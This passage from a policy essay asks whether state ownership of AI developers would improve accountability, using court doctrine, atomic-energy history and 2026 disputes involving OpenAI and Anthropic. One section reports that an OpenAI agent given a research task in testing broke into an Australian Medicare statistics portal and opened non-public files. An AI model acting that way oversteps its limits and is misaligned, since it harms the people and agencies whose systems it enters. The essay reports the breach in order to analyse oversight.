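The Court reasoned that choosing a military design is a discretionary function. If suppliers had to pay for the government's choices, they would pass the cost on to the government, and its protection would be worth little. A serviceman's family usually can't sue the government over a service-related death either, so the defence may leave nobody to compensate them.

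AI models might not qualify, because nobody writes precise specifications for everything a trained model will do, whereas an engineer can specify which way a hatch opens. A company that sold the army the same model it sold to everyone else would have a weak defence. Its defence would be stronger if officials had approved the safeguard that failed, or had ordered the company to remove it. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to be honest with the government, but it does not require them to warn the public.

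The state secrets privilege can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without looking at the report. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge must then be satisfied that disclosure poses a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not insist on seeing the document if the danger is clear without it. Once the privilege applies, nobody can use the evidence, even if the claimant badly needs it.

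The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. Decades later the daughter of one victim found the report, by then declassified. It described maintenance failures on the aircraft and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment. A judge who had read it in 1953 might well have ordered the Air Force to hand it over.

The government can also claim the state secrets privilege in lawsuits against private companies, because the privilege depends on what the information is. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men who said that the CIA had sent them abroad to be tortured sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned the flights. An appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five after the government claimed the privilege. A private AI developer that did secret work for the government could get the same protection, but a takeover for national security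 would probably make far more of a developer's work secret.

Federal ownership could also prevent states from enforcing their AI laws against a developer. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities, including TVA power stations, obtain state pollution permits unless Congress had clearly agreed. Congress changed the law the next year. By the same reasoning, California probably could not enforce SB 53 against a federal AI laboratory without Congress's permission.

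### The Medicare portal incident

An incident in Australia shows how much these rules could matter. In an internal test, OpenAI told an agent to research medical spending. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then took almost a month to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI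 safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian news coverage.

OpenAI sent the notice by email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice it until the next afternoon. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on September 15, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email was sent. The public learned of the breach on September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said the government would also look into why its own systems had missed the breach.

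Albanese then complained to Altman directly. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew from the United States to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI. He told its members that the company's response "was not good enough" and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

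The whole process depended on the company choosing to report itself, which is uncomfortable for supporters of outside oversight. According to the Czech public broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and both said they would welcome a duty to report.

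On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise developers for hiding incidents or refusing independent checks. Officials will also consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. The recommendation on compulsory reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it. The government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027.

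OpenAI has suffered few consequences beyond embarrassment. Some Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge the company. But HeadTopics reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. He described the direct effects of the breach as minor, so a mild response may have been proportionate. But a more serious breach would have raised the same doubts about whether the law applied.

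The Australian government was not very open either. It has kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons. Journalists could not study the recommendations before they questioned Albanese, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. On November 23, however, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and these showed how slowly the warning had moved through the government. On this point the government gave a fuller account than OpenAI. No comparable set of OpenAI's internal messages has come out, so the public must largely take the company's word for what it did between August 12 and September 10.

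### The same incident at a government laboratory

Suppose instead that employees of a US government laboratory had run the agent from computers in the United States.

Australian officials might have heard sooner. The two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together, and an American official could have called the Signals Directorate instead of writing to a public mailbox. But the laboratory would have discovered a flaw in a foreign government's website, and the United States does not always disclose the flaws it finds. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials weigh the benefit of getting a flaw fixed against its value for intelligence and other purposes. They would have had good reason to disclose this one to a close ally, but neither government would have had much reason to tell the public.

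The Australian Parliament could invite an American official to explain, but it could not compel one to come. In practice it would have had trouble compelling Kwon, too. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to cooperate, because it was asking Australia to change its copyright law so that companies would train models there. A laboratory with no customers would not have needed anything from the committee. Albanese could have complained to the president, but he might have preferred to do so in private because Australia depends on the United States for its defence.

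American forums would have had more power to investigate. An inspector general could have examined the laboratory's records, and congressional committees could have questioned its director, perhaps behind closed doors. But committee members answer to American voters, few of whom would be angry about an Australian website. An Australian journalist could have filed a FOIA request, since the act allows requests from foreigners. But the laboratory could have refused if the test was classified, and the act bars American intelligence agencies from releasing records in response to requests from foreign governments.

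Claims for compensation would probably have failed in both countries. The Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials planned the act in the United States. Services Australia's losses were in Australia. It could sue OpenAI in an American court without facing this exclusion, although it would still have to prove a loss.

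In an Australian court the laboratory could have claimed foreign state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not ordinarily judge another country's government. Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act 1985 makes exceptions for commercial transactions and for personal injury or damage to tangible property caused by acts in Australia. Copying files does not damage tangible property, and the laboratory had acted from abroad. Courts elsewhere disagree about where a hack takes place. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an American appeals court held Ethiopia immune for allegedly putting spyware on a Maryland man's computer, because part of the conduct occurred abroad. In 2024 the Court of Appeal in London let two dissidents sue Bahrain over spyware, but their claim was for psychiatric injury.

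In *PT Garuda Indonesia v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2012), Australia's highest court refused immunity to an Indonesian state-owned airline that the regulator had accused of fixing freight prices. A foreign public corporation that sold AI services in Australia could likewise have to answer to Australian regulators for those sales. It would have a better claim to immunity for a research test that earned no money.

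The planned Australian regulator would also have less power over the laboratory. It could fine a company that sold AI in Australia or perhaps drive it out of the market, but a foreign government laboratory might have no sales there to lose. Australian prosecutors could try to charge individual employees, but they would probably claim immunity for official acts and would be safe as long as they stayed in their own country.

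Americans would have had a stronger claim if the laboratory had broken into an American hospital's computers. The exclusion for foreign claims would not have applied, and a patient who was harmed could have argued that employees had broken a specific safety rule. If the employees had only chosen to run the agent with fewer safeguards, the government would have argued that this choice was a discretionary function. A private developer could not use this defence in its own right.

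The table compares a US government developer with a private one. "Stronger" means the forum would have more power to question the government developer or impose consequences on it than it has over a private company.

| Forum | Effect of becoming part of the state | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, on constitutional rights | Dependent on legal form | The Constitution binds departments and permanent public corporations, but not most contractors or companies under temporary control |
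| Courts, on the reasons for a decision | Dependent on legal form | The Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies but not contractors |
| Courts, on compensation | Dependent on legal form | Departments have broad immunity, while a corporation like TVA has much less |
| The press and public, through FOIA | Dependent on legal form | The act covers agencies and government-controlled corporations, with exemptions for secrets |
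| Inspectors general and GAO | Stronger | They can examine the developer's whole programme, though less easily in intelligence work |
| Congress, through the budget | Dependent on legal form | A developer with its own revenue may not need annual funding |
| Congress, through subpoenas | Weaker | Officials can claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department may not prosecute them |
| State regulators | Weaker | States need Congress's permission to regulate federal bodies |
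| Criminal prosecutors | Weaker | They can charge individual officials but not the United States |
| Foreign courts and regulators | Weaker | Foreign state immunity blocks most claims outside commercial activity |

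## Whether governments police what they own and keep secret

Auditors would have more power over a government developer than over a private one, but that power might go unused. The best evidence on whether anybody would use it is how governments have handled other dangerous things they owned. The precedent people most often raise for AI is American atomic energy, where the same government built the bombs, owned the factories, wrote the safety rules and decided what the public could know.

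### Seven members of Congress

At first the army paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had already given the Corps of Engineers, so the project did not need its own vote. By early 1944, however, officials expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, which was more than they could find without help from Congress, so they briefed seven of its 531 members. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the scientist Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

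The leaders then hid the money in a spending bill. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, says Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody who had asked about it.

The seven could in principle have refused the money, but they knew only what the project's leaders had told them, had no independent way to check it, and had promised to prevent public discussion. In Bovens's terms, they had information but almost no debate.

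Other members of Congress were told much less. In February 1945 Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described his dealings with them in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). He wrote that the project had by then cost $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people. He declined to answer several further questions from a House subcommittee, which did not object. The War Department had also refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated waste in war production, visit the plant in Washington state.

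Representative Albert Engel of Michigan was more persistent. He had heard rumours of waste and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project, although he supervised one of the funds that paid for it. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being. In May General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, guided Engel and four other members around the Tennessee plant for two days. They came back convinced that the money was well spent. Even Engel had asked only about waste, not about whether the United States should build or use such a weapon.

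The secrecy of the Manhattan Project kept information from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents much of what he had learned about the bomb, so by the summer of 1945 the Soviet government knew more about it than nearly every American legislator. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes the project as the template for later secret programmes, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

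Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" for the project's managers, because it let them make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. They had a good reason to hide the bomb's design and purpose while Germany might have been building one too. That reason doesn't explain as well why a congressional committee on waste could not inspect a building site.

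### The strongest committee Congress ever had

After World War II, the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy largely under military control. Congress instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five members, which at first also had custody of the finished bombs. This improved accountability, but it also suited President Truman, who had turned against the military bill partly because it would have made the commissioners hard for him to dismiss.

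The same law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, created an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes its powers, which few committees have ever matched:

- **Information.** The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work.
- **Delay.** From 1951 the AEC had to lay certain plans before the committee and wait, normally for 30 days, so that Congress could block them. The first to need this were agreements to share secret data with other countries.
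- **Money.** From the mid-1950s the AEC needed the committee's approval for new construction, and from 1963 for all its spending.
- **Appointments.** The committee's senators examined the president's nominees to the AEC.

The committee also had about 20 staff, at a time when most committees could legally have only four professionals and six clerks. If any law could make a secret government project answerable to a legislature, this one should have.

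Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did police the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in some ways. In the 1950s, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information from the committee because he was also advising President Eisenhower in confidence. The committee fought him until he declined another term, and it confirmed his successor only after the new nominee promised to cooperate.

But the committee kept the information to itself. Senator Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons the country had and where they were only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, after 18 years on the Armed Services Committee. Other members of Congress could not easily challenge the committee's judgment because they could not see the evidence for it.

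The committee, like the AEC, also wanted more atomic energy, and it usually defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. One of its own members, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that he could hardly tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Because the committee had helped make many of the decisions, it was a poor judge of the results. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

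Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and then gave its ordinary committees the right to be "fully and currently informed" about nuclear matters, which spread the information among members with different interests. A similar committee for AI could not have all the old committee's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot block executive decisions without passing a law.

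### Why Congress split the AEC

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission had to persuade companies to build reactors and also decide whether the reactors were safe enough to run, so every strict safety rule made companies harder to persuade.

The Atomic Energy Commission often put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety. In the mid-1960s it asked scientists to update an earlier estimate of the damage a reactor accident might cause. Their working figures included as many as 45,000 deaths, and the commission did not publish the study until 1973, when it faced a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. In November 1974 David Burnham of the New York Times reported, using the commission's own files, that it had spent at least ten years trying to suppress its scientists' findings about reactor safety.

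Congress had voted to abolish the AEC a month earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons. The companies that owned the reactors kept them.

The split did not settle the matter permanently. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude. In 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners and ordered the agency to license reactors faster. Still, an agency whose main job is safety has regulated reactor owners for half a century, and few people in or outside the industry want the AEC back.

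A government can also have this conflict of interest because it needs an industry's money, as Norway does with oil. Until 2010, one office of the US Interior Department both inspected offshore oil rigs and collected billions of dollars a year from oil and gas companies. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that April, the department split inspection and revenue collection between separate offices.

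### The people downwind

The 1974 split covered civilian reactors but not weapons. Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC carried out about 100 nuclear tests above ground in Nevada. It preferred to test when the wind was blowing away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so much of the fallout landed on ranches and small towns in Nevada and Utah. The commission, which wanted the tests to continue, also measured the radiation, decided how much was acceptable and told residents that they were in no danger.

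Ranchers were among the first to sue. More than 4,000 sheep died near Cedar City, Utah, after the nuclear tests in the spring of 1953. The government blamed poor nutrition and other causes, and the ranchers lost in *Bulloch v. United States* (1956). When the files came out more than 20 years later, the same judge, Sherman Christensen, concluded that the government had deceived his court. He ordered a new trial in 1982, but an appeals court overruled him.

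The AEC had been more open with some businesses. In 1997 Senator Tom Harkin pointed to records showing that it had warned Eastman Kodak where fallout was likely to land, because radiation spoiled photographic film. It had not warned dairy farmers, although children could swallow radioactive iodine in milk. The Institute of Medicine later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer. The range is wide because so little could be established that long after the tests.

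In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people claimed that fallout had caused cancers and other injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as examples for the rest. In 1984 he found the government negligent because it had not properly measured people's exposure, warned them about it or told them how to reduce it. Some precautions, such as telling people to stay indoors or wash their clothes, would have cost very little. He decided that fallout had probably caused ten of the 24 cancers.

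An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987. It held that the officials had been free to decide how to protect the public, so the discretionary function exception made the government immune even if they had decided badly. Judge Monroe McKay agreed reluctantly and wrote that the victims' plight was a matter for Congress. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the nuclear tests and later developed certain cancers. Unlike plaintiffs in a lawsuit, they did not have to prove that fallout was the cause. The government paid about $2.6 billion under the act to more than 40,000 people, including uranium miners and workers at the test sites.

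The law expired in June 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it as part of a large tax and spending act, raised the payment to $100,000 and set a deadline of December 31, 2027 for new claims. Congress also added New Mexico, where families near the first atomic test had waited 80 years. Guam, which says it received fallout from the Pacific tests, is still not covered.

A government can therefore compensate people for harm it caused, and may do so more simply than a court would. But the victims had to find enough sympathetic members of Congress, and many died before Congress acted. People harmed by a secret AI project would also have to know that the project was the cause, and its role might be harder to detect than a cloud of fallout.

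### Who made the weapons plants clean up

The US government's nuclear weapons plants polluted their surroundings for decades. At Hanford, in Washington state, the government still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked. In December 1949, operators there deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment related to detecting Soviet nuclear plants. People living nearby found out in 1986, after local campaigners and journalists pressed the Department of Energy into publishing 19,000 pages of records.

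The Department of Energy had claimed that the Atomic Energy Act let it regulate itself. That arrangement began to change after a small newspaper in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a report on the Y-12 weapons plant. According to the report, published in 1983, about 2.4 million pounds of mercury were lost or unaccounted for. Two environmental groups sued, and in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* (1984) a federal judge ruled that the national hazardous waste law applied to the plant.

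The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the obvious body to enforce that law, but the Justice Department held that one federal agency could not sue another, because both worked for the president. Most of the pressure therefore had to come from outside the federal government. Washington state used the threat of a lawsuit to obtain a cleanup agreement for Hanford in 1989, with deadlines it could enforce. The state has since gone back to court over missed deadlines. The Energy Department began turning some of the waste into glass in October 2025, under a court-approved timetable.

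Ohio tried to fine the Department of Energy for pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations. Within months, Congress changed the hazardous waste law to allow such fines.

Prosecutors had more success with contractors. In 1989 the FBI and EPA raided Rocky Flats, a government weapons plant in Colorado run by the contractor Rockwell International. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The Department of Energy owned the plant and supervised the work, but none of its officials faced charges.

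Private contractors ran most of the weapons plants, so civil servants did not cause these failures alone. Hanford's neighbours could sue the contractors in ways they could not sue the government. But the cases took about 25 years and the government paid the contractors' legal costs, so the companies had little to fear from being sued.

Outsiders eventually made the government clean up, which is somewhat reassuring about democratic institutions. But they needed a newspaper, a records law, independent courts, state governments with their own lawyers, and a Congress willing to amend its laws, and these didn't work together until the federal government had been making weapons for about 40 years. The cleanup is unfinished, and the remaining work is estimated to cost more than $500 billion.

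### Public and private plants under the same laws

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, and governments might behave better when they run ordinary facilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this by comparing public and private facilities that did the same work under the same American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants (11 percent public) and 1,009 hospitals (18 percent public) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied all 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people (about 89 percent public) from 2010 to 2013.

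They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They allowed for a facility's size or output, its past violations, earlier action by regulators, and the income, unemployment and racial makeup of the surrounding county. They also allowed for differences between states and between years. The table gives their estimates of how public facilities compare with similar private ones.

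| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious violation of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
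| Fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. Just over 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke an air pollution rule in a given year, so the 9 percent increase amounts to about one more facility in every hundred. The difference also became statistically insignificant when Konisky and Teodoro expanded the sample from power plants and hospitals to all types of large air polluters.

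The evidence on violations is better than the evidence on punishment, where only one of the three differences was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data covered nearly every facility, not just a sample. But they also say that significance tests help separate real patterns from chance, and chance remains a plausible explanation for two of the three differences. An earlier study of water utilities, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro think its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for the different methods.

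They explain the pattern by arguing that public managers find the rules harder to obey and less risky to break. A private company that needs a new filter can usually raise its prices, while the manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges. A public plant that breaks the rules has no shareholders to alarm and little risk of closure, and it may have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, lost in court over the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

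Regulators also have less reason to punish a public body. When a regulator fines a city's water utility, the residents it is supposed to protect end up paying. The regulator cannot threaten to shut the utility down either, just as the EPA, Konisky and Teodoro note, could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

This theory only partly fits a government AI developer. A project that politicians believed essential to national survival would probably not be short of money, so its managers would lack the usual excuse for breaking safety rules. The Manhattan Project's leaders got almost everything they asked for. But the project would be even harder to punish than a water utility, because it would be the only one of its kind and the president might have staked his reputation on its success.

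The comparison also depends on rules that inspectors can check. A laboratory can measure the lead in a glass of water, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a frontier model is. Most of the public facilities in the study also belonged to cities and counties, while an AI developer run by the American government would be federal. Only 64 of the power plants and hospitals were federal, too few to show much about how one part of the national government treats another.

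Private AI developers may not behave like private water companies either. A regulator can easily close a small power plant, but it would hesitate to close OpenAI if the armed forces and half the country's offices relied on its models. The private company would then be as hard to punish as a public one, which would shrink the gap between public and private.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study, and Newswise reported that he and Teodoro cautioned against rushing into privatization. Their article mentions privatization as one possible remedy, along with more money for public bodies and stricter enforcement. The study builds on *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (1977), in which James Wilson and Patricia Rachal went further. They suggested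 that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily management in private hands.

### State-owned companies

A government developer that sold AI services would be a state-owned company. For its report *State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption* (2018), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 347 directors and managers at 213 such companies in 34 countries. About 42 percent said that corruption or other irregular practices had occurred in their company in the previous three years.

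The survey did not include a comparable group of private companies, so it does not show that they are less corrupt. The *OECD Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) examined 427 bribery cases and found that employees of state-owned companies had received about 80 percent of the money. But it covered only bribes to public officials, which excludes bribes between private companies, and many of the bribe payers were private companies trying to win contracts.

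Thierer's R Street Institute essay quotes the OECD's warning that political interference in state companies blurs lines of responsibility and weakens accountability. The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* also warn that if the state takes too little interest in a company it owns, the managers may run it for their own benefit. The OECD recommends that governments set public goals for each company, leave daily decisions to a qualified board, publish audited accounts and keep the officials who act as owners separate from those who regulate the market. It does not conclude that governments should sell everything they own.

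Many governments accept this advice and then depart from it when a company becomes politically important. They would find it very hard to follow with an AI developer, especially if Thierer is right that officials would want to influence its models' answers.

### What private companies have hidden

Private companies have also concealed serious harm. From the 1950s, the chemical company DuPont used a compound called PFOA to make Teflon at its plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its own tests had found PFOA in local tap water, but most residents did not learn this until the early 2000s, after a farmer whose cattle were dying had sued. DuPont had no military secret to protect, yet residents waited nearly 20 years, about half as long as people near Hanford waited to hear about the 1949 release.

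The cases differed more in what happened next. The farmer's lawyer obtained DuPont's internal documents through the courts, and the EPA settled with the company for $16.5 million. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $670 million to some 3,550 people with cancer and other diseases. DuPont could not argue in its defence that a decision about its waste was a matter of public policy. The fallout victims lost their case even though a judge had found negligence.

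A partial public stake does not seem to prevent concealment. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The German state of Lower Saxony held 20 percent of the company's votes and two seats on its supervisory board. Its representatives did not uncover the cheating, which came to light after researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars on the road. Regulators with no stake in the company then forced it to admit it.

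### Secrecy, self-regulation and ownership

The government owned the weapons plants, regulated them and kept their secrets, so their history alone cannot show which of these roles did the most damage. The table compares the plants with two cases that each had mainly one of the three features, and with DuPont's plant, which had none.

| Case | Secret for national security? | Regulated by the body that ran or promoted it? | State-owned? |
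|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests and weapons plants | Yes | Yes, at the plants until the 1980s | Yes |
| Civilian reactors before 1974 | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly no |
| Public water utilities | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| DuPont's chemical plant | No | No | No |

Secrecy explains why Congress knew so little about the Manhattan Project, why the sheep ranchers lost in court and why Hanford's neighbours had to wait until 1986 to learn about its radioactive releases. Private ownership would not have helped much, because contractors had to keep the same secrets. Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In 1947 the AEC ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". President Clinton's advisory committee on radiation experiments made the order widely known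 in the 1990s. The committee was a good example of a government investigating its own past, but by then most of the people responsible were dead or long retired.

The AEC withheld the safety study, and its successors left waste in the ground, because each regulated itself. Self-regulation caused trouble even where companies owned the reactors. Congress reduced the problem with civilian reactors by creating a separate regulator, and courts reduced it at the weapons plants by applying the ordinary waste laws. The testing programme combined self-regulation with secrecy, since the AEC set the limits on fallout and controlled most of the evidence about it.

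Government ownership most clearly weakened accountability after harm had occurred. The claims in *Allen* failed because of immunity, the EPA could not sue the Department of Energy, and Ohio could not collect its fines. Congress could have removed each of these obstacles in advance, and later removed some. Where the state owned a plant but neither kept it secret nor regulated itself, as with most public water utilities, the record was only somewhat worse than that of private companies.

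A public AI utility with published tests and an independent regulator would therefore be much less risky than a secret national project. But the argument from survival supports the secret project, and the project's supporters would probably expect an outside regulator to cause delays and leaks. Defenders of the Atomic Energy Commission raised much the same objections to outsiders who sought information about the contents of nuclear fallout.

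## Whether control without ownership leaves anyone answerable

In 2026 the US government twice tried to make important decisions for Anthropic without owning it. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models, and punished it for refusing. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, a model the company had released three days earlier. In each case the company and the government could each say the other was responsible for the result.

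### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

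Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If an agency had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, the company could have learned about it only from someone else.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

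Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and did not complain that its models were insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

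### What the Defense Production Act allows

A company that deliberately refuses a compulsory contract under the Defense Production Act commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The president can impose such a contract only if he considers it necessary for national defence, and the company must fulfil it ahead of other orders. His power over distribution is narrower, because he can control the general civilian market only for scarce and essential materials. Trump used the act in March 2020 to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators.

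The Pentagon already had Claude, so it did not need priority over other customers. It wanted the same product without Anthropic's conditions, and it is unclear whether the act lets the government demand that. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a model retrained to do what Claude refuses to do would be a new product.

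Government lawyers would probably have replied that terms of sale cover matters such as price, not what a buyer does with the goods afterward. The government could also have rewritten the regulations. No court had to decide, because Hegseth carried out his other threat.

### The blacklisting and two lawsuits

Amodei said publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. Some agencies, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the change. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

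The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began to comply within days. The official reasons came later. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the measures in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and Anthropic said the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

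In the California case, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had relied on a law about sabotage by an "adversary", which did not let him stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. It also required him to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He had asserted this, but Lin saw no sign of which measures he had considered. An obvious one was to buy from another company, which she agreed the Pentagon could do. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

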